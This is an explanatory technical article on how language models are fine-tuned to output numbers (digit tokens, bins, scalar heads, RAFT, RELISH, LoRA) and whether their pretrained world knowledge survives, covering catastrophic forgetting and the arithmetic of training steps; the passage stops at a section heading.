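# Why a language model fine-tuned to output numbers can keep its knowledge of the world

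## What it means for a number-predicting language model to keep its knowledge

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large collection of documents. Researchers call this first, long training pretraining. Engineers often train the model further to return a quantity instead of prose, such as a price, a forecast, a quality score or the motor commands of a robot. For example, suppose the pretraining documents included guidebooks, news reports and encyclopedia articles about thousands of cities. An engineer then trains the model on descriptions of places, each paired with its population density, until it answers every address with only a number. It is not obvious whether its number for a street in Lyon still depends on what it learned from those guidebooks.

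In *GeoLLM*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2023) built models of this kind. In one prompt, they gave map coordinates, an address on Sixth Avenue in Manhattan and a list of ten nearby places with their distances, and asked for the population density on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. A fine-tuned version of OpenAI's chat model GPT-3.5 correctly answered 9.0. *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility* (2026) uses the same scale to have newer models, including GPT-5.4, score urban neighbourhoods.

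The model could produce a correct 9.0 by using what it learned about Manhattan from pretraining text, or by using an association it learned from other Manhattan addresses during retraining. It could also rely on the distances, since ten named places within 1.4 kilometres of one point suggest a crowded area, even without any information about New York. Only what it learned from the pretraining text would count as kept world knowledge, meaning information about things outside the text itself, such as where Paris is or what a hammer is for.

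### From text to a prediction

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single digits. Hugging Face, which publishes a widely used library of language-model software, lists a default vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for Llama, a family of models from Meta. The model stores a vector for each token, in this case a list of 4,096 numbers, and replaces every token of the input with its vector.

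The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the default Llama. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as making two additions to the running vector of every token. One comes from attention, which copies in information from earlier tokens; the other comes from a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector of each token separately:

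new vector = old vector + attention's contribution + feed-forward block's contribution

A token's hidden state, or activation, is its vector at a given layer. The hidden state of the token "Lyon" starts out as the same list of numbers in every document. A few layers later, it also reflects the words before it, so it differs between a sentence about the French city and one about a person called Lyon. Because attention carries information forward, the hidden state of the last token can reflect the whole prompt.

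The output head is the layer that turns this last hidden state into a prediction, and everything before it is the backbone. In an ordinary language model, the head is a matrix W with one row per token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the hidden state h gives one score per token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "Lyon is a city in", the token "France" should receive a high probability.

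To obtain numbers, an engineer can leave this head in place and train the model to write digits. Manvi and colleagues did so with Llama 2, which writes three tokens for each answer: "9", then ".", then "9". The alternative is to remove the head and attach a far smaller one. In its simplest form, which Su and Lease (2026), in *RELISH*, count among the "predictive heads", it computes

ŷ = w · r + b

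where r is a vector that summarizes the hidden states (the state of the last token, say, or the average over all tokens), w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and ŷ is the predicted density.

With Llama's default dimensions, the token head has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, while the one-number head has 4,096 weights plus the constant. Even the token head holds under 2% of the weights in a seven-billion-weight model. Swapping the heads removes the model's means of producing words, but the swap itself leaves the rest of the network exactly as it was after pretraining.

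### Where the network identifies its input

The end of the network sets the output format, and most of the computation that identifies the input happens earlier. This is the main reason to think that a model could stop producing text and still use what it learned from text.

Identification begins with reassembling names and words that the tokenizer has split. A tokenizer may keep "table" as one token or split it into "ta" and "ble". If it splits the word, the layers have to combine the pieces before the model can use what it learned about tables. Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced this process in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. Attention passes a weak signal from the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward block merges that signal with the last piece's vector. In the twelve models they examined, this took place in the first 6% to 30% of the layers. They tested only English words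 that also exist as single tokens, so their results do not cover most place names. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) summarizes older evidence that early layers also join the tokens of a named entity, such as "Beats Music", into one representation.

The role of the later layers is less certain. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes that the next layers build up features of the thing identified, and that conversion into a next-token prediction starts only around the middle of the network. The paper calls this scheme tentative and its boundaries fuzzy, and bases it on models that are small by current standards. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) used a different method on eight models and found a closing phase, on average the last fifth of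 the layers, that aligns the hidden state with the output head. It also found that at about 20% of positions, the token the model will eventually produce is already the leading candidate in the earliest layers. The layers therefore can't be divided cleanly into those that process the input and those that prepare the output. For the density model, we can claim only that the layers that establish which city the prompt is about mostly come before the layers that determine whether the model outputs a sentence or 9.0.

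A model can also fail to identify what the input refers to, and then it can't use its stored knowledge, however well that knowledge has survived. Manvi and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 on coordinates without names, and it returned 5.2 for the same spot on Sixth Avenue. This is a single example, and the longer prompt supplied distances as well as names, but the result is consistent with pretraining text referring to places by name far more often than by latitude.

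### What further training does to the network

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a narrower task. The training program compares the model's outputs on a batch of examples with the correct answers, then changes each weight by a small step in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Weights that the engineer excludes from these steps are called frozen.

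If the whole backbone is frozen and only a new head is trained, fine-tuning cannot erase anything the backbone stores, though the head may use little of it. If the backbone is also trained, errors in the predicted density are used to update every layer, including the early ones, and nothing in the procedure protects information that the density task does not need. Placing the output head at the end of the network therefore makes it possible for the model to keep its knowledge but does not guarantee it.

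Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on a new task. It is usually measured by a drop in accuracy. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a drop may mean either that training erased a fact or only that the model no longer retrieves it, and that a single test score cannot distinguish the two.

### Four senses of keeping knowledge

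"The model kept its knowledge" can therefore mean several things, each with its own test.

Knowledge may still affect the numbers. One test is to replace "Lyon" in the prompt with the name of a mountain village, keep all distances the same, and see whether the predicted density falls. Neither name can appear in the fine-tuning data, because the model could have learned the place's density there.

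In one sense, a model keeps its knowledge if it can still state it in words, for example by answering "France" when asked "Which country is Lyon in?" This sense is the closest to everyday usage, but this ability is also the easiest to lose for reasons unrelated to geography. A model with a one-number head cannot answer until someone puts the old head back. A model that writes digits still has its token head, but training on digits alone changes that head too. Each training step raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of the others in proportion to the probability they received, so a token that is never correct is only pushed down. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced a substantial part of forgetting to these entries of the output head when they trained models on text with a very different vocabulary, such as Korean. They also trained on mathematics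 and program code, but not on bare numerical answers. When they trained on English instructions, most of the forgetting they could locate was in the backbone instead.

The knowledge may be decodable from the activations. To test this, a researcher records the hidden state at "Lyon" and fits a small separate function, often a linear probe, to compute the country from it. If this works, the information is present at that layer, but later layers may not use it. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) state this limit for their own probes in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*.

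Finally, a little training may restore the knowledge. After training on a few hundred questions and answers about other cities, the model might again name the country Lyon is in. The examples must leave out Lyon, or the training would be teaching the fact again. The training must also be short, because any large enough network will learn geography from enough examples. Quick recovery is evidence that the model kept its knowledge only if a model that never had it needs much longer.

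None of these guarantees the others. For example, a robot arm that runs on a fine-tuned language model might follow an instruction to put the hammer where it belongs by setting it down beside the pliers, but respond to the typed question "What is this object called?" with another string of motor commands. What the model learned about hammers still affects its numbers, even though it cannot name one. Brief training on ordinary questions might or might not restore its ability to name the hammer, and the arm would put the hammer in the right place either way. A linear probe could also fail to find this knowledge, because it detects only information that the hidden state holds in a linear form, whereas the model's own layers can use other forms.

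The opposite pattern is just as possible. A density model with a frozen backbone and its old token head still available could describe Lyon fluently while its numeric head relied on the distances between nearby places and ignored the name. A probe can also decode information that has no visible effect on any output. Yuchi and colleagues found something close to this in models that had not been fine-tuned for the purpose. When asked which of two differently written numerals was larger, Mistral-7B answered at chance level, 50%, while a probe on its hidden states was right 96% of the time. A fact may also remain in the weights without reaching the hidden states, if fine-tuning has disturbed the step that retrieves it. In that case, neither the model's numbers, its words nor a probe would reveal the fact until some brief training repaired that step.

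### World knowledge and skill with sequences

Pretraining on text teaches a model to recognize patterns as well as facts about the world. A document that mentions an unusual surname once will probably mention it again, lists keep the form they started with, and numbered headings go up by one. A network that predicts text well has to detect repetition, alternation and steady change, and it can use the same skills on a column of figures. It can continue 3, 5, 9, 5, 3, 5, 9 with another 5 without knowing what the figures measure.

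A model can predict monthly ice cream sales using both patterns in the numbers and knowledge of the world. The sales peak every twelve entries, and a model can extend that pattern without any information about ice cream. Suppose instead that the model receives only the October and November figures and the name of the city. If it predicts a rise for Sydney and a fall for Oslo from identical figures, it is using information about hemispheres and summers that the figures do not contain.

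Both abilities can carry over from text to numbers, and the most common check, the random-initialization control, does not distinguish between them. In this control, researchers train a network with the same architecture but random starting weights on the same numerical task. If the pretrained network does better, pretraining helped, but the benefit may have come from the facts about Sydney, the ability to spot a twelve-month cycle, or merely starting weights that make training go more smoothly. To show that the model uses world knowledge, an experiment must also keep the figures the same and change what they describe, as with the two cities.

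## How a language model is made to output numbers

To turn a language model into a predictor of population density, an engineer has to choose an output format and a loss, which is the formula that scores how wrong an output is during training. Both choices affect how much the network has to change before it gives good answers and whether it can still produce words afterwards.

### Writing the number in digits

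The simplest method keeps the token head and trains the model to write the number as text. For a correct density of 7.8, the model predicts "7", "." and "8" in order, with the correct earlier tokens already in its input. The loss is cross-entropy, the same formula that pretraining uses:

loss = −log p("7") − log p(".") − log p("8")

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the target is the single digit 7 and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, however the remaining 0.4 is distributed. It is the same whether the model puts that 0.4 on "6" or on "2", although 6 is much closer to 7. In a longer number, a mistake in the first digit can likewise add no more to the loss than a mistake in the last.

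Tokenizers can further obscure how close two numbers are. *Estimating Numbers without Regression* (2023) gives the example of $799, which one common tokenizer splits into "79" and "9", so it shares no token with $800.

A model can still learn from examples that 6 is close to 7. If comparable streets have densities of 6, 7 and 8, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives each digit a probability that matches how often it occurs. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning* that with unlimited data the model would recover the true distribution. With a few thousand examples, however, the loss doesn't help the model with the order of the digits, so it has to rely on what it learned in pretraining.

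### From probabilities to one answer

A model that writes digits assigns probabilities to possible answers, from which the engineer must get one number. Suppose the model accurately assigns a street a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 9. Ordinary decoding returns the most likely answer, 7, whose expected squared error is 0.4 × (9 − 7)² = 1.6. The mean, 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.8, has the lowest possible expected squared error, 0.96. Song and Bahri (2025) give the general rule in *Decoding-based Regression*: the mean is best for squared error, the median for absolute error, and the most likely value for exact matches.

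An engineer can compute the mean without retraining, either by sampling several answers and averaging them or by weighting each candidate in a fixed list by its probability and adding up the results. But the mean is sensitive to small errors in the probabilities that cross-entropy hardly penalizes. If the target is 7 and the model puts 99% of the probability on 7 and the last 1% on either 8 or 1,000, the loss is about 0.01 in both cases, but the mean is 7.01 with 8 and 16.93 with 1,000.

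Lukasik and colleagues therefore train on the error of the mean itself. Their method, regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT), uses the loss

loss = (y* − Σ p(y) · y)²

where y* is the correct number and the sum runs over the candidates y. The candidates can be very coarse. The digits 1 to 5 are enough to represent any value between 1 and 5, because every such value is a weighted average of 1 and 5. The drawback is that the probabilities no longer have to describe what the model expects. For a target of 7.8, 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 9 gives zero loss, and so does 0.2 on 7 and 0.8 on 8.

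The main test used Gemma-2, a family of language models from Google, to predict the star rating of an Amazon review from its text, with 10,000 training examples per product category. For wireless products, the two-billion-parameter model had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 0.70 stars after cross-entropy training with ordinary decoding, and 0.67 when the researchers took the mean. The error was 0.51 with a separate numerical output trained on squared error, and 0.47 with RAFT. With the nine-billion-parameter model, taking the mean after cross-entropy training raised the error from 0.78 to 0.86. Across all the Amazon categories and a sentence-similarity test, RAFT beat the separate output by at most 0.04, so most of the improvement came from training on numerical error.

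Lukasik and colleagues also ran the random-initialization control, in which the small model's error on wireless products was 0.94 with the separate output and 1.85 with RAFT. Cross-entropy training failed altogether. RAFT's small advantage therefore depended on pretraining, which the paper attributes to RAFT's closeness to next-token prediction. A pretrained model already gives sensible probabilities to "1" through "5" before the first RAFT step, whereas a new numerical output typically starts with large errors. This benefit comes from the model's knowledge of how to write ratings, which is different from knowledge of wireless products.

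### Adding distance to the digit loss

A less drastic change is to keep cross-entropy and add a penalty that grows with the distance between the predicted number and the correct one. *Regress, Don't Guess* (Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Number Token Loss. The penalty applies only where the correct token is a number, so ordinary words in the same answer keep their usual loss.

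*Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) sets out the two main variants. The first takes the mean of the predicted digits and squares its distance from the correct one. Half the probability on 6 and half on 8 then gives a penalty of zero for a target of 7, even though the model has given 7 itself no probability. The second variant avoids this by using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to reach the correct digit:

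penalty = Σ p(j) · |7 − j|

The penalty for the half-and-half prediction is 1. In the earlier example, a probability of 0.4 adds 0.4 to the penalty if it is on "6" and 2.0 if it is on "2", a distinction cross-entropy doesn't make. The penalty is still computed one token at a time. If each digit is a token, an error of one in the first digit of 70 is penalized as much as an error of one in the last, although the first error changes the number by ten and the second by only one.

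In a direct comparison on one regression task, Zausinger and colleagues found that this loss could match a separate numerical head. They tested models of up to three billion parameters. *HouseholdBench* (2026) fine-tunes language models to predict the economic behaviour of households. Adding the penalty improved both numerical and probability predictions over ordinary fine-tuning, with about 1% more computation. *DEL* (2026) proposes a loss based on digit entropy and reviews an earlier method that also builds distance into the loss.

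### Dividing the range into bins

The model can also output the interval that contains a number instead of spelling the number out. The engineer divides the scale from 0.0 to 9.9 into, say, ten bins and gives each one a token. The loss is −log p(correct bin), and the prediction can be the centre of the most likely bin or an average of all the centres, weighted by probability. Google DeepMind's RT-2, a robot-control model, outputs its motor commands as bins. If the bin tokens are new, their rows in the output head are not pretrained, so the model has to learn what "bin 7" means from the fine-tuning data.

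*Estimating Numbers without Regression* compared changes to notation, vocabulary and architecture, and concluded that tokenizing numbers by their place on the number line is enough to make a language model "numerate". The number of bins matters, though. Wide bins blur the answer, and narrow ones contain too few examples. Song and Bahri derived the trade-off for a smooth distribution between 0 and 1, with 2ᵏ bins and N training examples:

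expected error ≈ C / 4ᵏ + 2ᵏ / N

C is larger when the distribution has steeper slopes. Doubling the number of bins divides the first term by four and doubles the second. In the paper's test on a bell curve with 16,384 examples, about 32 bins worked best.

Digits reduce the problem because different numbers share the same tokens. Three digits can label a thousand intervals using only ten tokens. When Song and Bahri used only 1,024 examples and more than 512 intervals, a model that wrote the number in steps did clearly better than the formula predicts, while a model with a separate output for each interval followed the formula closely. They suggest that the step-by-step model tends to learn smooth distributions and so fits less of the noise.

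### A scalar head

The options so far all produce tokens. A scalar head instead applies the formula from the previous section, ŷ = w · r + b, to a summary r of the hidden states. Its usual loss is the squared error:

loss = (y* − ŷ)²

For a target of 7, an output of 6 has a squared error of 1 and an output of 2 has a squared error of 25. If similar streets have a density of 7 in 60% of cases and 9 in the rest, training with this loss moves the head's output towards the average, 7.8, which doesn't show that the values clustered at 7 and 9. Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, commonly use this kind of head.

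Before training, engineers usually rescale the targets, for example by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, because raw values in the thousands would produce very large squared errors. The head's weights w normally start at random, so its first predictions are poor. If the backbone is trainable, those early errors also change the backbone's weights before the head has learned to use the hidden states.

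A variant uses the old output head. The engineer picks one special token and trains its score before the softmax to equal the number. The main Gemma-2 comparison above used this variant for its separate numerical output.

Song and Bahri compared scalar heads, digits and bins without using a language model. Each output method received features from the same kind of feed-forward network, and the digit method used a small transformer, with one layer and 32 units, to write the number token by token. On artificial functions with five input variables and about 100,000 training examples, the rank correlation between predictions and true values was 89.6 out of 100 for digits, 89.1 for a scalar head and 88.9 for bins. With twenty variables, the scalar head and bins did slightly better than digits, at 86.8 against 86.1. On real data tables with up to 10,000 examples each, digits beat the scalar head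 in most tasks. A model can therefore learn to write numbers as tokens without pretraining on text, so a good score from a digit-writing model does not by itself show that it has retained knowledge.

### A separate network that reads the hidden states

A scalar head takes only the summary vector as input. If that vector is an average over fifty tokens and the evidence for a density lies in one place name, averaging can dilute the evidence. A larger output network can take every token's hidden state as input and learn which tokens to weight most. Robot models often use such networks to generate movements, and some block the network's training signals from reaching the backbone.

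Su and Lease built RELISH, a small network that turns the hidden states from a language model's second-to-last layer into a number. It starts with one learned vector, the summary. An attention step compares the summary with every token's hidden state and adds information from the most relevant ones. A small feed-forward block then transforms the result. After three rounds of these two steps, a linear formula converts the summary into the output number. RELISH has 3.4 to 3.7 million trainable weights, at most 0.04% of the number in the language models they attached it to, and the language model's own weights stay fixed.

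They compared it with the other methods on four backbones: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and 32B, and Gemma 3 27B. Of the six datasets, two covered the similarity of two English sentences, three covered the quality of machine translations, each for a different language pair, and one covered the quality of statistical program code. Some of the methods used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The table gives averages over all datasets and backbones. The correlation is Pearson's, multiplied by 100, and the error is the root mean squared error as a percentage of the range of the scores.

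| Method | Backbone | Correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | frozen | 55.0 | 25.1 |
| Prompt with 128 examples | frozen | 52.3 | 22.2 |
| Prompt, mean of sampled answers | frozen | 56.0 | 25.5 |
| Linear head | frozen | 44.4 | 23.1 |
| Two-layer head | frozen | 56.3 | 17.8 |
| RELISH | frozen | 72.9 | 12.6 |
| Digits, cross-entropy | LoRA | 57.2 | 18.9 |
| Digits, cross-entropy, mean of answers | LoRA | 61.8 | 17.9 |
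| Linear head | LoRA | 44.9 | 23.5 |
| Two-layer head | LoRA | 55.9 | 17.7 |
| RAFT | LoRA | 66.1 | 15.7 |

The three heads on frozen backbones used the same pretrained models, yet their correlations ranged from 44.4 to 72.9. Su and Lease gave the two-layer head about as many trainable weights as RELISH, so size alone does not explain the difference. If a test of what a model has kept uses a simple head, a poor result may mean only that the head failed to extract information that the hidden states contained.

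On these tasks the linear head did worse than digits, and LoRA hardly helped it, whereas on Amazon reviews even a linear head on averaged hidden states did far better than digits with cross-entropy. The tasks and training set-ups differ, so these results don't show that either format is better in general. RAFT was more accurate than RELISH with fewer than 256 training examples, but RELISH was more accurate with more than 512. These tasks mostly test whether a model understands the sentences or code it is given, so high scores are weak evidence about stored facts such as where Lyon is.

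### Reasoning in text before the number

A model can also write out its reasoning before it outputs a number. For the density model, the reasoning might be that Lyon is a large city and the street is near its centre, followed by the answer 8.1. Writing this out can bring stored facts into the model's input before it outputs a digit. It also makes training harder, because the engineer has correct answers for the final number but not for the reasoning.

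In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, a formula rewards each final number, and training makes the text of the better answers more likely. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" The model wrote eight answers to each question. The reward used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster gets the lowest, and so best, expected score by stating the event's true probability.

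Other AI agents first researched each question and put a summary into the prompt, so the model did not have to rely on memory. The model then reasoned in text and used a tool to describe several scenarios, each with a weight and a distribution over when the event might occur. The combined distribution gave the final probability.

Mantic tested the model on questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The site's "baseline score" is equivalent to 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to what happened, so a forecast of 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models in the comparison. Raising the probability given to the true outcome from 65% to 69% on every question would produce about the same gain.

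Without the prepared research and the scenario tool, training added only 3 points, and the model never reached the 38.6 that the untrained version scored with both. Much of the performance therefore depended on outside information and tools, so the score does not measure what the model remembered from pretraining. The training questions also covered August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the test tournament. The model did not train on the test questions, but it could have learned something about how events turned out in those months. Thinking Machines' public recipe, *Forecasting with RL*, splits its questions by date instead.

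For its next system, Mantic trained Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, to do the research as well as the forecasting. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (November 2026) describes a pool of 45,000 training questions that language models generated from the news. Most of the questions are about quantities, such as the number of ships in a region. The model searches records that stop at the date of the question and submits a probability distribution. The reward is a log score, the logarithm of the probability the model placed on the outcome.

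A single outcome is a noisy measure of how good a forecast distribution is. In Mantic's simulation of 250 outcomes, an overconfident forecast beat an accurate one 60% of the time, even though the accurate one had the better average score. Mantic therefore used a reward that mixed the score on the real outcome with the expected score under a reference forecast from several leading models. On 200 numerical questions from after the model's knowledge cutoff, the resulting model was about as accurate as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at a medium setting, for a fifteenth of the cost. Because the reward includes the reference forecast, some of this accuracy may come from the reference models rather than from Inkling's pretraining.

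### Distance from the original training task

Training a model to write numbers as digits with cross-entropy loss stays closest to pretraining. It keeps the same head and loss, and only narrows the range of texts. The Number Token Loss adds one term to this loss. Training the model to output bins also keeps the head and the loss, but may add rows to the head. A model that reasons before giving the number still uses its head to write sentences, although reinforcement learning replaces the usual loss with a reward.

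RAFT departs further from ordinary text generation than it appears to, because it keeps the language head but uses a loss that no longer requires the model to write the answer. For a target of 3, a model could put a probability of 0.6 on "5" and the remaining 0.4 on ordinary words, and the weighted sum would be exactly right. A scalar head or a separate network like RELISH departs furthest, because the model then returns its number without using the language head. Putting the old head back fully restores the model's writing only if the backbone stayed frozen. If the backbone changed, the old head receives hidden states that differ from the ones it was trained on, and the quality of the text depends on how large the change was.

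## Which weights to train, and why stored knowledge can survive the update

After choosing the output format, the engineer must decide which weights to train. The usual options are to train only the new head, add a small set of trainable weights with LoRA, or train the whole network.

Training only the head leaves the backbone's knowledge intact, but training all the weights usually fits the new task better. Training all the weights puts that knowledge at risk, though models often keep much of it, partly because of the arithmetic of a training step.

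### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

LoRA leaves a pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W = W₀ + (α / r) · A · B

The engineer chooses the rank r and the scale α. If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096 and r is 16, then A is 4,096 × 16 and B is 16 × 4,096, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Most implementations start with random values in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. In Su and Lease's comparison of numerical outputs, the LoRA weights amounted to between 0.26% and 0.42% of the language model's own.

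B reduces the layer's input x to 16 numbers, and A uses those numbers as weights in a sum of 16 vectors. LoRA can therefore change the layer's output in at most 16 directions, but it doesn't limit how far the output moves in them. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) analysed a simplified attention network and found signs of a threshold in the size of the added matrix beyond which forgetting sets in, and another in the depth of the network.

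Deleting the added matrices A and B restores the original model exactly, so LoRA never erases facts from the pretrained weights. But while the matrices are in place, they can stop the model from retrieving those facts.

### What one training step changes

Suppose the scalar head reads the last token's hidden state h, so that ŷ = w · h + b, and the loss is (ŷ − y)², where y is the correct density. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is the direction in which a small change to h raises the loss fastest:

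gradient on h = 2(ŷ − y)w

If the answer is 7 and the model predicts 8, the gradient is 2w and training pushes h in the direction −w. If the model predicts 6, training pushes h in the direction +w. Training on addresses in Lyon and Oslo therefore pushes the hidden state along the same line, with different signs and strengths. If the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama, the other 4,095 may hold information such as which language people speak in Lyon, and this loss does not push on them directly.

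The error signal then passes back through the earlier layers. To see which other inputs a step affects, take one output u · x of a linear layer, where x is the layer's input and u is a row of its weights. Let δ be the rate at which the loss changes with this output, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Gradient descent changes u by −ηδx. For a different input x′, the output therefore changes by

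change = −ηδ(x · x′)

With η = 0.1, δ = 2 and x · x = 1, the output for x changes by −0.2. If x · x′ = 0.1, the output for x′ changes by −0.02, and if the two inputs are perpendicular, it doesn't change at all. Two random vectors of length one in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64 in magnitude. If the dot products between hidden states for unrelated subjects were that small, a training step on an address in Lyon would barely change the output for a question about photosynthesis.

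Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, derived the same result for a whole training set. In a two-layer linear network with squared error, every update to the first layer is a combination of the training inputs, so an input perpendicular to all of them keeps exactly the features it had after pretraining. Such an input exists only if the training inputs don't span the whole input space. Ten thousand training tokens could span all 4,096 dimensions of a Llama layer, and protection would then depend on the overlaps being small rather than zero.

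Training also tends to preserve knowledge that improves the predictions. If the density model relies on the name "Lyon" to recognize a large city, a step that weakened this association would raise the error on other Lyon addresses, and later steps would tend to restore it. This protects only the knowledge that the task needs. If the distances to nearby places already predict the density well, the model can lose the association with the name with little increase in error. Knowing which composers were born in Lyon doesn't affect the loss, so the loss creates no pressure to remove or preserve that knowledge.

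### Where the small-step argument breaks down

A deep network mixes directions from layer to layer, so low overlap at one layer does not guarantee low overlap at the next. The general version of the formula compares gradients over all the trainable weights. If g_old is the gradient of the loss on an old task and g_new the gradient on the new one, a small step on the new task changes the old loss by about

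−η(g_old · g_new)

as *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) sets out. The old loss rises if the two gradients point in opposing directions and falls if they agree. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) notes that in language models these products are rarely zero, even between separate problems. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, use a related formula to predict how the old outputs will drift. It is exact for a linear head on a frozen backbone but only a local approximation when the backbone changes.

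Small effects also add up. In the example above, ten training inputs that each overlap x′ by 0.1 and push its output in the same direction would together change that output by −0.2, as much as one step changed the output for x. Most engineers also use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size. On Adam's first step, a weight with a gradient of 0.02 moves about as far as one with a gradient of 2, so a weight that matters little to the density task can still change a lot.

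Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how far the small-step argument holds in real language models. They fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA and tracked 64 facts in each run. For each fact they measured the margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most probable wrong one. They then made small changes to the weights and recorded how the margins responded. A linear formula fitted to these responses predicted the effect of further small changes with a correlation of 0.974 to 0.998.

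However, five preregistered predictions about forgetting failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which the formula had been checked. These runs used plain gradient descent. Under Adam, the margins stopped responding in proportion to the nudges after about ten steps. A stricter formula held in every condition, but it gives a guarantee only for facts whose sensitivity changes little during training. The small-step argument can therefore explain why a fact survives one update, but it isn't enough to predict the effect of thousands.

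### Why a new head can damage good features

The model's number for an input can become wrong even if its pretrained features stay the same, because the head is changing too. For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a single feature h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, which the head multiplies by v. If the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has already found perfect features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, then a head with v = 1 would be correct for every input.

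Now the head starts at v = 0, and we train all the weights on one example, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, with the correct answer 1. With very small steps, v rises to 0.79 and b₁ rises to 1.27, so their product matches the correct answer. The weight b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ was zero during training. For the new input x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the network returns 0.79 instead of 1. The pretrained feature for this input is unchanged, but the head has adapted to the altered feature of the training example.

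If the engineer trains the head first and keeps b₁ and b₂ frozen, v rises to 1. Training all the weights afterwards changes nothing, because the error is already zero. Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result and tested it on image classifiers. They compared training all the weights, training only the head, and training the head first and then all the weights. The table gives average accuracy in percent, on images like the training set and on ten test sets that differed from it.

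| Weights trained | Similar images | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then all | 85.7 | 68.9 |

One test resembles the density problem. The classifiers learned to recognize land use, such as a hospital or an impoverished settlement, from satellite images of North America, and the researchers tested them on images of Africa and Europe. Accuracy there was 32.0% after full training, 36.6% with only the head trained, and 36.8% with the head trained first.

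The measured features broadly fit the theory. Full training moved the features of familiar images further than those of unfamiliar ones, although the difference was modest in the animal dataset (0.0188 against 0.0167). Training the head first reduced the movement by a factor of 10 to 100. Full training still beat head-only training when the test images closely resembled the training images, and it could also do so when the pretrained features were poor.

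These experiments used image models with class labels, but the proof covers squared error with a new linear head, the usual way to build a scalar output. For a density model, the practical advice is to train the head on the frozen backbone until its error stops falling before unfreezing the rest. A model that writes digits starts with a pretrained head, so it should suffer less from this problem.

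### How small an update can be

A fact has a better chance of surviving if the new task needs only a small change to the network. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few adjustable numbers a task requires. Instead of training each weight separately, they trained a short list of d numbers, and a fixed random projection P spread these over the whole network:

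new weights = pretrained weights + P(d trained numbers)

They then looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. If full training gave 85% accuracy, for example, the target was 76.5%. For RoBERTa-Large, a model with hundreds of millions of weights, training 207 numbers was enough to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, a task with about 3,700 training examples. A similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions needed 774. The smaller and older BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same two tasks.

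When the researchers pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and repeated the measurement during pretraining, the required number fell steadily. It also tended to be lower in larger models. Pretraining had apparently built most of what the tasks needed, so fine-tuning only had to redirect it. This supports the idea that knowledge can survive fine-tuning, but only indirectly, because the study didn't test what the models forgot. The result also shows only that a small update exists, and ordinary training can still produce a much larger one.

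Training all the weights on a harder task can produce an update of high rank. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B on Python code and examined the difference between the old and new matrices. Capturing 90% of the variation in this difference required a rank 10 to 100 times higher than engineers typically use for LoRA, and the rank grew during training. The derivation above suggests how this can happen. In a linear layer, each token contributes an update of rank one, and the updates from many different tokens add up to a matrix of high rank.

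### How much LoRA forgets

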